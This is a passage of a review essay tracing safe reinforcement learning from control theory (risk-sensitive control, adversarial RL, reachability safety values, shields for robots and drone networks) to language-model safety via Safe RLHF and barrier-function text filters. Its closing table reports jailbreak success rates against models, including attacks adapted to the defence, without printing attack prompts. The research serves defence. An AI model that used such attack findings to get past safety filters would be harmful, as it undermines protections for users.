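I doubt the omission did much harm. Researchers had to make an argument twice, but they did not lose a method. Ray and colleagues cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 whose experiments had already shown the trouble with fixed penalties. Those experiments took computing time, but a fixed penalty is an obvious baseline that researchers would probably have tested anyway. Achiam and colleagues were also using constrained MDPs by 2017, so researchers had not all settled on penalties.

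### Risk and the worst case

The second case concerns a result from control theory that links two kinds of caution. To give rare, very high costs more weight than they have in an average, an engineer can minimise an exponential function of the total cost C:

(2/θ) ln E[ exp(θC/2) ]

For small θ this is close to E[C] + (θ/4) Var(C), so θ acts as a price on variability. In 1973 David Jacobson studied this cost for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. He showed that the best controller is also the best one in a game against an adversary, who chooses the disturbance w to maximise

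C − (1/θ) Σ w²

The adversary gains whatever the controller loses, but pays 1/θ for each unit of squared disturbance.

A single step shows why the two problems agree. Suppose the controller steers the system to m, noise w of variance 1 moves it to m + w, and the cost is p(m + w)². Then

(2/θ) ln E[ exp(θp(m + w)²/2) ] = pm²/(1 − θp) + constant

max over w of [ p(m + w)² − w²/θ ] = pm²/(1 − θp)

The constant does not depend on m, so both problems lead to the same choice of m. Both expressions also become infinite as θp approaches 1.

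In 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle connected the exponential cost with H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that limits the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. The earlier example x′ = x + u, with a disturbance w added and a cost of x² + u² per step, shows what an engineer gives up by being cautious:

| θ | Best controller | Average cost per step, noise of variance 1 | Worst cost per unit of squared disturbance |
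|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u = −0.62x | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.3 | u = −0.80x | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| approaching 0.5 | u = −x | 2.00 | 2.00 |

No controller can bring the last column below 2. If θ is above 0.5, the adversary's penalty is less than 2 per unit, so it can keep gaining by making the disturbances larger, whatever the controller does. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the general condition for this.

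### Learning against an adversary

Machine-learning researchers did take up the game. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2000) started from H-infinity theory and trained an "actor" against a "disturber". For a linear system, their learner found the policy and value function that the theory gives. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, their controller coped with changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that made a standard learner fail.

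Seventeen years later, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the foot against the direction of motion. Their adversary pushes on chosen points of a simulated robot, such as its feet. The robot's policy and the adversary take turns training, each while the other is held fixed.

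Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. On four tasks with simulated swimming, hopping and running robots, adversarial training produced a higher average reward than ordinary training, even in tests without an adversary. The best policies differed less. Adversarial training raised the top score from 5,093 to 5,444 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but lowered it slightly for the hopper and the swimmer. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction.

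Both the game and the treatment of model errors as disturbances therefore carried over from control theory. Pinto and colleagues cite Morimoto and Doya and a textbook on H-infinity control by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard, but not Jacobson or Glover and Doyle. They aim to improve the worst few percent of outcomes and say that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller percentage. In the linear case, Jacobson's result would have given them an exact relation between the adversary's strength and an attitude to risk. They noticed that very strong adversaries made learning unstable, but gave no way to calculate how strong an adversary can be before this happens.

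Training the controller and adversary in turns can fail even when the game has a solution. Suppose the adversary in the example is penalized 3 per unit of squared disturbance. The game's solution, u = −0.82x, keeps the worst cost at 2.48 per unit, so the adversary gains nothing by attacking it. But if training starts from u = −0.62x, the best controller for average cost, a steady push raises the cost by 3.62 per unit. This exceeds the adversary's penalty, so it gains more the harder it pushes, without limit. Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force, which rules out infinite pushes, but the adversary can still overwhelm a weak policy.

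In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar analysed this training scheme for linear systems with quadratic costs. They found that greedy turn-taking can easily destabilise the system, and proposed alternatives with stability guarantees. The problem also arises in nonlinear systems. Zhai, Luo and colleagues point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) that if a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. An adversary that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust.

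This comes closer to a real loss, because the results had been in print for decades and might have spared researchers a training scheme that can fail on the simplest systems. But the results apply exactly only to linear systems and are at best a rough guide for a running robot. Isolation also cannot fully explain why they went unused, because Pinto and colleagues cited a book by one of the researchers who later analysed the flaw. The two lines of work had met by 2021 in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, which covers both kinds of control and cites both adversarial learning papers.

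### Recht's tests on linear systems

Recht asked how much extra data learning methods need when they don't use a model of the system. He tested methods on linear systems with quadratic costs, for which the best controller is known, without giving any method the system's equations.

In his simplest test, a mass starts one unit from its target and a force must bring it there:

position′ = position + velocity

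velocity′ = velocity + force

The cost is the squared position plus a multiple of the squared force, and the system has a little noise. Each simulation lasts ten steps. The model-based method applied random forces for one simulation, estimated the equations by least squares, and computed the best controller for the estimates. Those ten steps were enough to estimate the equations to three digits and produce a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and TRPO, needed thousands of times as many samples.

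That huge gap does not apply to every model-free method. Least-squares policy iteration, which estimates Q-values without a model, also succeeded with ten observations.

Least-squares policy iteration did much worse in a harder test, based on the cooling of a data centre. Three heat sources warm one another slightly, and without cooling each one's deviation from its target temperature grows by about 1 percent per step. The objective gives cooling a weight of 1,000 and temperature deviations a weight of 1. Least-squares policy iteration failed to find a decent controller even with far more data than the model-based methods needed, and did worse than random search.

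Simply trusting an estimated model was risky here too. If the deviation of one heat source, considered alone, is multiplied by 1.01 at each step but the estimate is 0.9, the source seems to cool down by itself. The computed controller then removes less than 0.5 percent of the deviation per step, and the deviation keeps growing. Recht also estimated the size of the model's error and designed a robust controller for that range. This combination of statistics and robust control stabilised the system far more reliably.

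Recht suggests that the difference in data arises because a step in a system with d state variables gives a model-based learner d equations, one for each variable, but gives a learner of Q-values only one.

These tests arguably favour model-based methods, because the true system is linear and the learner assumes that it is, so it only has to estimate a few numbers. Nobody can describe a robot hand holding a sponge with so few. Many researchers also argue that a good policy can be simpler than a good model. For example, a person can learn to catch a ball without being able to predict its flight in detail.

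Recht defends the tests because engineers work hard to make real systems nearly linear over their normal range, and because a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw. His first test also weakens the argument that a simple policy is easier to learn than a more complex model. The policy had only two unknown numbers and the model had six, yet policy gradient needed far more data.

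Recht found similar waste on harder problems. With two colleagues, he used random search to train linear policies for the simulated walking robots used as standard benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning, and matched the best published results. Four research communities had developed random search independently, and one of its first inventors, Rastrigin, had wanted to balance a pendulum. The walking tasks also came from control research, where Tassa, Erez and Todorov had designed them to test a predictive controller. In Recht's view, that controller's gaits looked considerably better than those of popular learning methods, but it planned with a model that the learning methods didn't have.

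So this case passes the test when engineers have a usable model, or can fit one from a little data, but learn without it. Recht's results are much weaker evidence about a robot that makes and breaks contact with objects nobody has modelled.

### What learning without a model made possible

Drone racing gives the best evidence that the separate path also led somewhere new. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two methods from optimal control. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it with MPC. Contouring control also follows a planned path but chooses its own timing. All the methods used the same simple model of the drone, and the learner practised in a simulator built from it. Song and colleagues recorded average lap times and the share of successful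 flights:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Song and colleagues then found that the learner's advantage came from its objective, not from better optimisation. When they gave it the same tracking objective as MPC, it followed the planned flight less accurately than MPC did. They also trained two policies with the same algorithm, one to track the planned flight and one to make progress towards the next gate. Only the second got through every gate in the realistic simulator.

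The planned flight uses all of the motors' thrust and leaves none for corrections, so a drone that falls behind may be unable to reach the point its controller is tracking. The progress objective rewards the learner at each step for the distance by which the drone has come closer to the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating, so there is no planned point to fall behind. This objective is too irregular for standard optimal control, so control engineers split the task into a plan and a tracker.

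The learner also lost 10 points for a collision, the kind of fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues warn against. The penalty probably did little harm here because a drone that crashes also loses the race, so the goals of speed and safety largely coincide.

The results on the real drone somewhat overstate the learned policy's advantage. Other teams had flown the optimal-control methods more cautiously, with lower thrust or after tuning by an expert. Flown this way, trajectory tracking succeeded every time, with laps of 6.12 seconds, and contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was still faster, but it failed in 15 percent of its flights. On a more powerful drone, it flew 15 laps without a failure and then beat three champion human pilots, though a motion-capture system gave it nearly perfect knowledge of its position and it reacted with less delay than a person.

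Later work narrowed the claim. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined earlier comparisons in which learned controllers beat geometric control, a standard method for making a drone follow a path. They found that researchers had trained the learned controller on the task but tuned the geometric controller by hand, often for hovering. Some had also left out the geometric controller's feedforward terms, which use the path ahead to anticipate the next movement.

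Kunapuli and colleagues compared a learned controller with a geometric one, giving both the same objective, practice flights and information about the path. In 1,000 simulated flights of an ordinary drone, the learned controller's position error was 12 centimetres and the geometric controller's was 16. For a drone with an arm, the geometric controller scored slightly higher on the overall objective. It also settled exactly on the path, whereas the learned controller kept a small error but recovered faster from a bad start. When a drone had 1.5 seconds to catch a ball, the learned controller always caught it and the geometric one caught it about half the time. With 2 seconds, both nearly always caught it.

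The learned controller also depended more on its simulator than geometric control did. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained it without motor lag or thrust limits and then added them, its score fell to 2.9 out of 15, while geometric control scored 12.7 after the same change.

These weak comparisons are the clearest loss from the separation. The feedforward terms had been published and applied directly to the task, and by leaving them out, researchers overstated how much learning had achieved. Kunapuli and colleagues blame the small overlap between the two research communities, which made it natural for each to compare its methods mainly with others from the same community.

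The case for learning is stronger for walking robots. A planner for a four-legged robot has to decide when each foot touches the ground, and over 20 planning steps there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible schedules. Engineers therefore usually fix the gait by hand, which *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) says does not scale to complicated situations. The paper adds that such controllers need accurate estimates of the robot's position, which are hard to get outdoors or over long distances. A model-free learner can avoid the scheduling problem by commanding the joints directly and letting their motion determine when the feet land. *CTBC* (2025) traces this line of work from 2019. Its examples include Cassie, a two-legged robot that learned to climb real stairs without seeing them, and a walking policy that worked on hardware after 20 minutes of training in simulation.

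Learning has not replaced models in walking robots, though. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) argues that training with randomly varied simulator settings makes a policy too cautious. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) combines learning with MPC and reports that its system moved from simulation to hardware without such variation.

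It is harder to say whether the separation caused these gains. Researchers who had to prove stability before publishing would probably not have tried to teach a robot to climb stairs blind, so having a separate field with different standards may have helped. But fast simulators mattered too, and control engineers could have bought the hardware to run them. Kunapuli and colleagues ran 200 million training steps in about half an hour on one graphics card.

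## What has combining the methods produced for robots and networks?

Control engineers can compute exactly which states are safe, but only for small systems. Reinforcement learning can handle much larger systems but provides few guarantees. Much of the work that combines the two uses learning to estimate which states are safe.

### Learning the safe set

Reachability analysis on a grid is practical for up to about five continuous state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) replaced the grid with reinforcement learning and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 variables. A grid for 18 variables, with ten levels per variable, would have 10¹⁸ cells.

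Without a disturbance, the equation of reachability analysis is

V(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

where l(x) is the present safety margin and V(x) the worst from now on. A learner cannot safely use this equation as it stands. Suppose a robot stands still with a margin of 1 and can do no better than to go on standing still. The equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which is true if V is 1, but also if V is 0 or −5. A learner whose estimate is −5 will never correct it. Starting every estimate high avoids the problem in a table, but a neural network's errors go in both directions.

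Fisac and colleagues used a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

The discount factor γ works like the probability that the run continues after each step. If the run ends, the score is the present margin. With γ at 0.9, the equation for the standing robot becomes V = 0.1 + 0.9V when V is at most 1, and the only solution is V = 1. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, an update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ. Mathematicians call this a contraction. It guarantees a single solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting point. The ordinary discounted Bellman equation is a contraction too, so Q-learning needs only a new target:

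(1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max Q(s′, a′) }

On small problems, Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact solutions.

With the discount, the equation no longer gives the exact safe set. Suppose a walking robot has a margin of 1 but will fall after n steps whatever it does, and its margin will then stay at −1. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ, which is positive if the fall is far enough away. With γ at 0.9, the learner classifies the robot as safe if the fall is seven or more steps away, and with γ at 0.99, if it is 69 or more. This error is dangerous because the robot can no longer avoid falling. It disappears as γ approaches 1, so engineers raise γ during training, but each update then removes less of the error in the estimates.

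Hsu and colleagues found a discounted formulation that errs on the safe side. Their robot has to reach a target without failing, and a run that ends early counts as a failure to arrive. Discounting can therefore only shrink the set of states from which the robot is predicted to succeed. This holds for the exact solution of their equation, but not for a neural network's approximation. To keep a guarantee with a network, they have a supervisor check the learned policy's intended moves against a model and override them if necessary, so the method again needs the model that learning was meant to replace.

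Another remedy is to multiply each future margin by its discount and then take the most extreme product, as El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) do in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. The discount is positive, so it cannot change a margin's sign, and the set stays exact. They also prove that the equation is still a contraction. For the falling robot this gives −γⁿ, which is negative however far off the fall is. But with γ at 0.9 and a fall 100 steps away, the value is −0.00003, while a robot that never falls scores 0. A learned estimate would have to be extremely precise to tell them apart. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the set of successful states exact. Its value function gives a reward only when the system first arrives safely in a base set, and a smaller reward for later arrivals.

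These values measure only safety. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* adds the task by capping the value of future reward at the policy's own safety value. A policy whose reward value already exceeds the cap can raise this joint value only by becoming safer. The learner updates its estimate of the safety value quickly and that of the joint value slowly, much as Borkar's algorithm updated its critic and multiplier at different speeds. The convergence proof covers values stored in finite tables, but the experiments used neural networks, and the safe set is exact only as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

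### Safety values on a real humanoid

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often learned safety values are wrong. In simulation, the team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, then learned a value that predicts whether this walking policy will end in a fall or a collision. They then applied the values to recordings of the real robot while people pushed it or threw balls at it.

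With the one-step equation of Fisac and colleagues, news of a fall travels back only one step per update. Chen and colleagues instead take the worst margin over a random number of steps, which averages about 100 in their main version. The table gives the share of doomed states that each method called safe:

| Method | Simulation, flat ground | Real robot, pushed | Real robot, balls thrown |
|---|---|---|---|
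| One-step discounted equation | 49% | 45% | 72% |
| Worst margin over about 100 steps | 0.2% | 20% | 31% |
| Training on the outcomes of whole runs | 0.1% | 20% | 23% |

The longer look-ahead removes nearly all the errors in simulation but not on the robot. When people pushed the real robot, a version that looked ahead only two steps on average did slightly better, but a safety filter that relied on it would still miss 19 percent of doomed states. Chen and colleagues suggest that long look-aheads depend on predictable motion, and noisy sensors make the robot's motion harder to predict. The one-step method may also have done worse because training lasted only 2,000 updates.

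Learning safety values also takes many samples, which makes it hard to guarantee safety when a robot has to do this in a limited number of real-world attempts, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The opposite arrangement has done better on hardware. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), by Fisac, Gillula, Tomlin and others, computes the safe set from a model and lets the learner practise inside it. The model treated a quadrotor as a point mass. A supervisor intervened when the computed guarantee required it, or when new measurements cast doubt on the guarantee. The real quadrotor learned a suitable controller by policy gradient without crashing, and backed away when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in flight. The proof combines probabilistic and worst-case analysis.

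### Barrier functions around a learner, and learned ones

In 2019, Richard Cheng and colleagues used a control barrier function to filter the actions of a model-free learner. They started from an approximate model and learned the missing part with a Gaussian process, so the safety guarantee holds with high probability (level II). Their method also fits a network to the filter's past corrections and adds its output to the learner's proposal. The filter then has less to correct, and the learner explores around actions that are close to safe. They tested the method in simulation, on a pendulum and on a car in a line of traffic.

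Someone still had to supply the barrier function. A neural network can learn one, but the barrier condition has to hold at every state in a continuous range, and training enforces it only at the sampled states. Chen and colleagues therefore note that a learned barrier function must be verified separately before it guarantees anything. Engineers can also use a learned reachability value as the barrier function. This saves planning at run time, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator*, but the controller still has to compute the nearest permitted action at every step. Correcting actions can also make learning harder. In the example of the car near the wall, proposals of +1 and +2 both become 0, so the learner gets the same result from both.

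The clearest results on hardware come from filters that engineers add after training, such as the one that adjusted commands on a Kinova arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid. Adding the filter after training avoids the confusion it can cause while the policy is still learning.

### Adaptive joints under a learned gait

Adaptive control can also help when a robot changes after training. Vernade and colleagues demonstrated this on their simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah. They trained a policy with the actor-critic method SAC, and it learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then froze the policy and deployed it. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the friction in all six joints, as lubrication might. The policy's performance dropped sharply because its torques no longer suited the joints.

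The gait itself was still right. Vernade and colleagues therefore had the policy choose a target angle r for each joint, and gave the joint its own simple controller:

command = r − θ + k θ̇

Here θ is the joint's angle, θ̇ its speed, and k a gain that starts at zero. The controller changes the joint's effective friction coefficient from c to c − k. If the joint's own coefficient falls from c to c/2, a gain of k = −c/2 restores the old behaviour. The adaptive rule has to find this gain from data. Its reference model is a linear fit to 200,000 steps of normal running.

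With k fixed at zero, the robot did only slightly better after the change than it did with the original policy. With the adaptive rule, the joints again behaved roughly as they had in training, and the fixed policy could run again.

The test suited the method because Vernade and colleagues knew that only friction would change, so they adapted only the gain that offsets it. They also had to adapt the gain very slowly and keep it within a fixed range, an older fix called projection. A linear reference model cannot reproduce a foot hitting the ground, so the error between robot and model soon became too large to be useful. They replaced it with the one-step prediction error, which they say gives up the guarantees of the linear theory. They mention continuing to train the policy as an alternative but did not compare against it, and they set no safety limit. The experiment does show that a controller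 with one adjustable number per joint can make a failing neural network policy work again without retraining.

### A shield under a drone network

Peng and colleagues simulated drones that act as flying base stations. Each drone sends data to the ground, broadcasts messages that help the others avoid it, and has to stay at least 30 metres from them. It chooses a channel, a transmission power, and whether to hover or move one metre in any of four directions.

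A deep Q-learner makes these choices. Lagrange multipliers increase the penalties for missed broadcasts and excessive energy use, and for limits that apply at every step, Peng and colleagues add a squared penalty that grows during training. If a move would bring two drones too close or use too much energy, a fixed shield overrides the move, makes the drone hover and cuts its transmission power. The learner also receives a penalty for proposing such a move, which discourages it from doing so again.

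Over 100 test episodes with five drones, Peng and colleagues compared this system with a Q-learner without constraints and with a version of PPO for several agents that uses multipliers:

| Measure | No constraints | PPO with multipliers | Q-learner with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the 30-metre limit | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Avoidance messages delivered | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| Data sent to the ground | 65 Mbps | 65 Mbps | 50 Mbps |

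An idealised controller with perfect knowledge of the channels and no interference would send 76 Mbps. The first row does not compare the learning methods fairly, because neither baseline had a shield. Peng and colleagues also trained their own learner without a shield. It learned to keep its distance only after collisions during training, and it sent about 48 Mbps, compared with 55 with the shield. The shield therefore seems to have increased throughput as well as protecting the learner.

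The two kinds of constraint held up differently when drones were added. Peng and colleagues took the policy trained with five drones and ran it, unchanged, with six to ten. It almost never proposed an unsafe move, and the shield could stop the few that it did. But the limit that the multipliers had enforced in training failed as soon as one drone was added. Successful broadcasts fell to 84 percent with six drones and 52 percent with ten, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the limited spectrum, since there are only five channels.

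Their proof for the limits at every step is also weaker than it looks. It assumes that a policy that meets such a limit in total also meets it, on average, at each step. But a drone that comes within 20 metres of another at one step and stays 50 metres away at the next could meet the limit in total while breaking it at the first step. Peng and colleagues admit that the assumption looks stringent, and point to a fix that stops safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones. Even with that fix, the proof only describes what happens as the penalty grows without bound.

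In a second simulation, rubble blocks the direct path from a base station to four rescue teams, so the signal reaches them through a reflecting surface. The constrained learner met every team's signal requirement in all 100 tests, compared with 81 percent for an ordinary Q-learner. The constrained learner used about 48 percent more power, but the ordinary learner saved power partly by missing the requirement.

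### When the filter does all the work

Ibrahim and Nordin describe their wireless scheduler as provably safe, but their results do not support their claim of minimal performance loss. In runs of 1,000 time slots with four channels, their full method served about 1,000 packets, or one per slot. A learner whose unsafe schedules were cut down to safe ones served 2,300 to 2,700. The unconstrained learner served about 4,000, though this figure appears to include transmissions that would have interfered with one another.

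The further loss comes from what Ibrahim and Nordin call an empowerment budget. The budget starts at 8 and falls by 4 each time the filter corrects a risky proposal. When it is below 6, the system lets only one device transmit until the budget recovers. A single correction triggers this limit, and the learner proposed an unsafe schedule in nearly every slot. The budget added no safety, because the filter already made every schedule safe. Ibrahim and Nordin chose the strict setting deliberately and expect a looser one to serve more packets. As tested, the learner contributed very little, and a rule that let one device transmit at a time would have done about as well.

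### Testbeds and live networks

All these wireless results come from simulations. Around 2020, engineers at Ericsson applied safe reinforcement learning to the tilt of base-station antennas. They noted that the risk of degrading service had kept such learners off real networks, so they learned a policy from data collected by an existing, safe controller and evaluated it in simulation. In 2021 Qiang Liu and colleagues presented OnSlicing, which divides a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. It combines a constrained learner with a Simplex-like switch to a rule-based controller when a service agreement is at risk. On a small 4G and 5G testbed, it broke the agreements 0.06 percent of the time while learning. This is stronger evidence than a simulation provides, but the testbed had no paying customers. None of these systems was in service on an operator's network when its designers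 reported the results.

### Places to meet

Some of this work had a new venue in the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, which first met at MIT in 2019 and publishes its papers in the same series as the International Conference on Machine Learning. Recht, Tomlin and Zeilinger were among the editors of its 2020 proceedings. Other work appeared in existing venues, with Fisac and colleagues presenting their discounted equation at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation and the quadrotor work appearing in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*.

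Communications engineers have been less involved, but they now borrow from control. Peng and colleagues, for example, took the questionable assumption in their proof from a paper at the 2021 Conference on Decision and Control.

### Which combinations kept a proof?

| Combination | What the proof covers | What it depends on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Safety Framework* | safety while learning | the model and the estimated disturbance | real quadrotor |
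| Fisac and colleagues | a single solution that learning can approach | γ close to 1 for an exact safe set | simulation |
| Hsu and colleagues, with supervisor | safety of the executed moves | the supervisor's model | simulation |
| Chen and colleagues | a single solution that learning can approach | enough data, and sensors like those in training | recordings of a real humanoid |
| Vernade and colleagues | nothing after their change to the error | | simulation |
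| Peng and colleagues, multipliers | limits met eventually | the assumption about totals | simulation |
| Ibrahim and Nordin | no interfering transmissions | a correct list of conflicts | simulation |

A proof that learning converges is useful, but it does not guarantee that any particular action is safe. In all the combinations that can guarantee safe actions, a component that was not trained determines the final action, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that component's model.

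The drones' shield depends on simplifying assumptions in its model. In the simulation, a drone either moves exactly one metre or stops dead, so hovering is always a safe option. A real drone needs room to brake, like the car in front of the wall, and a shield that looked only one step ahead would act too late. The shield also needs to know where the other drones are, so Peng and colleagues assume a reserved radio channel that always delivers every drone's position.

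## Have these methods reached language models?

Researchers began using constrained MDPs to train language models in 2023 and adapting safety filters to them about a year later. The training methods needed almost no changes, but the filters lost most of their guarantees, because those guarantees depend on a trusted model of an action's effects.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process as a CMDP, using Altman's definition. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the dynamics within a single response are known exactly. The uncertainty is about whether the text is harmful and what its reader will do.

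### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. A single rating then has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is less harmful but also less helpful than a thorough answer.

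Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings, using the formula

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y′) − R(y)))

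A response that scores 1 higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons between them. A cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings in the same way. The safety labels fixed its zero point, so a positive cost means the response is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

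maximise E[ R(x, y) ]

subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and b is the limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO trained the language model on a weighted combination of reward and cost. The weight on cost was set by a Lagrange multiplier, which rose whenever the recent average cost exceeded b. Another penalty kept the model close to the version it started from.

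Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and ratings, trained the reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to their prompt set. On test prompts chosen largely to provoke harm, the three rounds reduced the share of responses that raters judged harmful from 53 to 2.5 percent. The final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, this means it would win about 89 percent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness.

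Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle weights did worse than the multiplier. But the multiplier needed tuning too, and they changed its starting value, its learning rate and the cost limit between rounds.

### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work reduces the computing resources this training needs or strengthens its guarantees. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for having to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model using ranked pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged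 and weighs reward against cost as the model generates text. The paper also describes RAD, a successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the last policy, not only for the average over training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for a method that doesn't fit a reward model and allows interactions to continue indefinitely.

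Safe exploration reached language models in November 2026 with *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits, including those run only to collect feedback. Its guarantee holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty, the approach that Ray and colleagues had wanted constraints to replace.

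*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project and tracks its progress with the same two models. These measurements can show that the optimisation works, but neither they nor a proof that training converges can reveal harmful responses that the cost model misses.

### Safety filters for text

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac treat a conversation as a game between an AI system and a person. They want critical human needs, such as avoiding injury, to be hard constraints. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave does no immediate harm, but the child may choose a metal bowl. As with the car approaching the wall, the filter has to act before the harm becomes unavoidable.

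In Bajcsy and Fisac's formulation, the state is the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation, and the dynamics are how its network updates that representation. The safe set contains the representations from which the chatbot can avoid harm whatever the person does within stated bounds. They prove that, with an accurate filter, a conversation that starts safe stays safe. But the theorem covers only harms that the chatbot detects, so a conversation still counts as safe if the chatbot fails to detect that a remark has hurt someone. They did not build the filter, and their evidence is a few exchanges in which GPT-4 identified hazards with microwaves.

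Other researchers built filters from control barrier functions. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one that removes candidate words if they would break a limit such as a toxicity threshold. It also reports a theorem that if a controller can add one token to the start of every prompt, then under mild technical assumptions a toxicity classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. The theorem implies that a suitable correction exists, but not that the classifier recognises harm.

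Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a filter to keep the toxicity score a fixed distance below its limit, which leaves room for errors. Their proof treats the network's layers as continuous time and omits the random choice of words, and they state that it does not cover deployed language models. They tested the filter on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

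Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, ran a larger test. Their state h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for the latest token. A classifier b, trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe, defines the safe set as b(h) ≥ 0. At each token, the filter finds the change u closest to the network's own that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

This is the barrier condition with very simple dynamics, in which the hidden state moves wherever the filter pushes it. The car's filter had to allow for stopping distance because a car cannot move that freely. Here, any early warning has to come from the classifier. Tran and colleagues labelled every token of an unsafe response "unsafe", so the classifier could learn the early signs of an unsafe response.

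They measured how often attacks produced harmful responses, without and with the filter:

| Model | Nine known attacks | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

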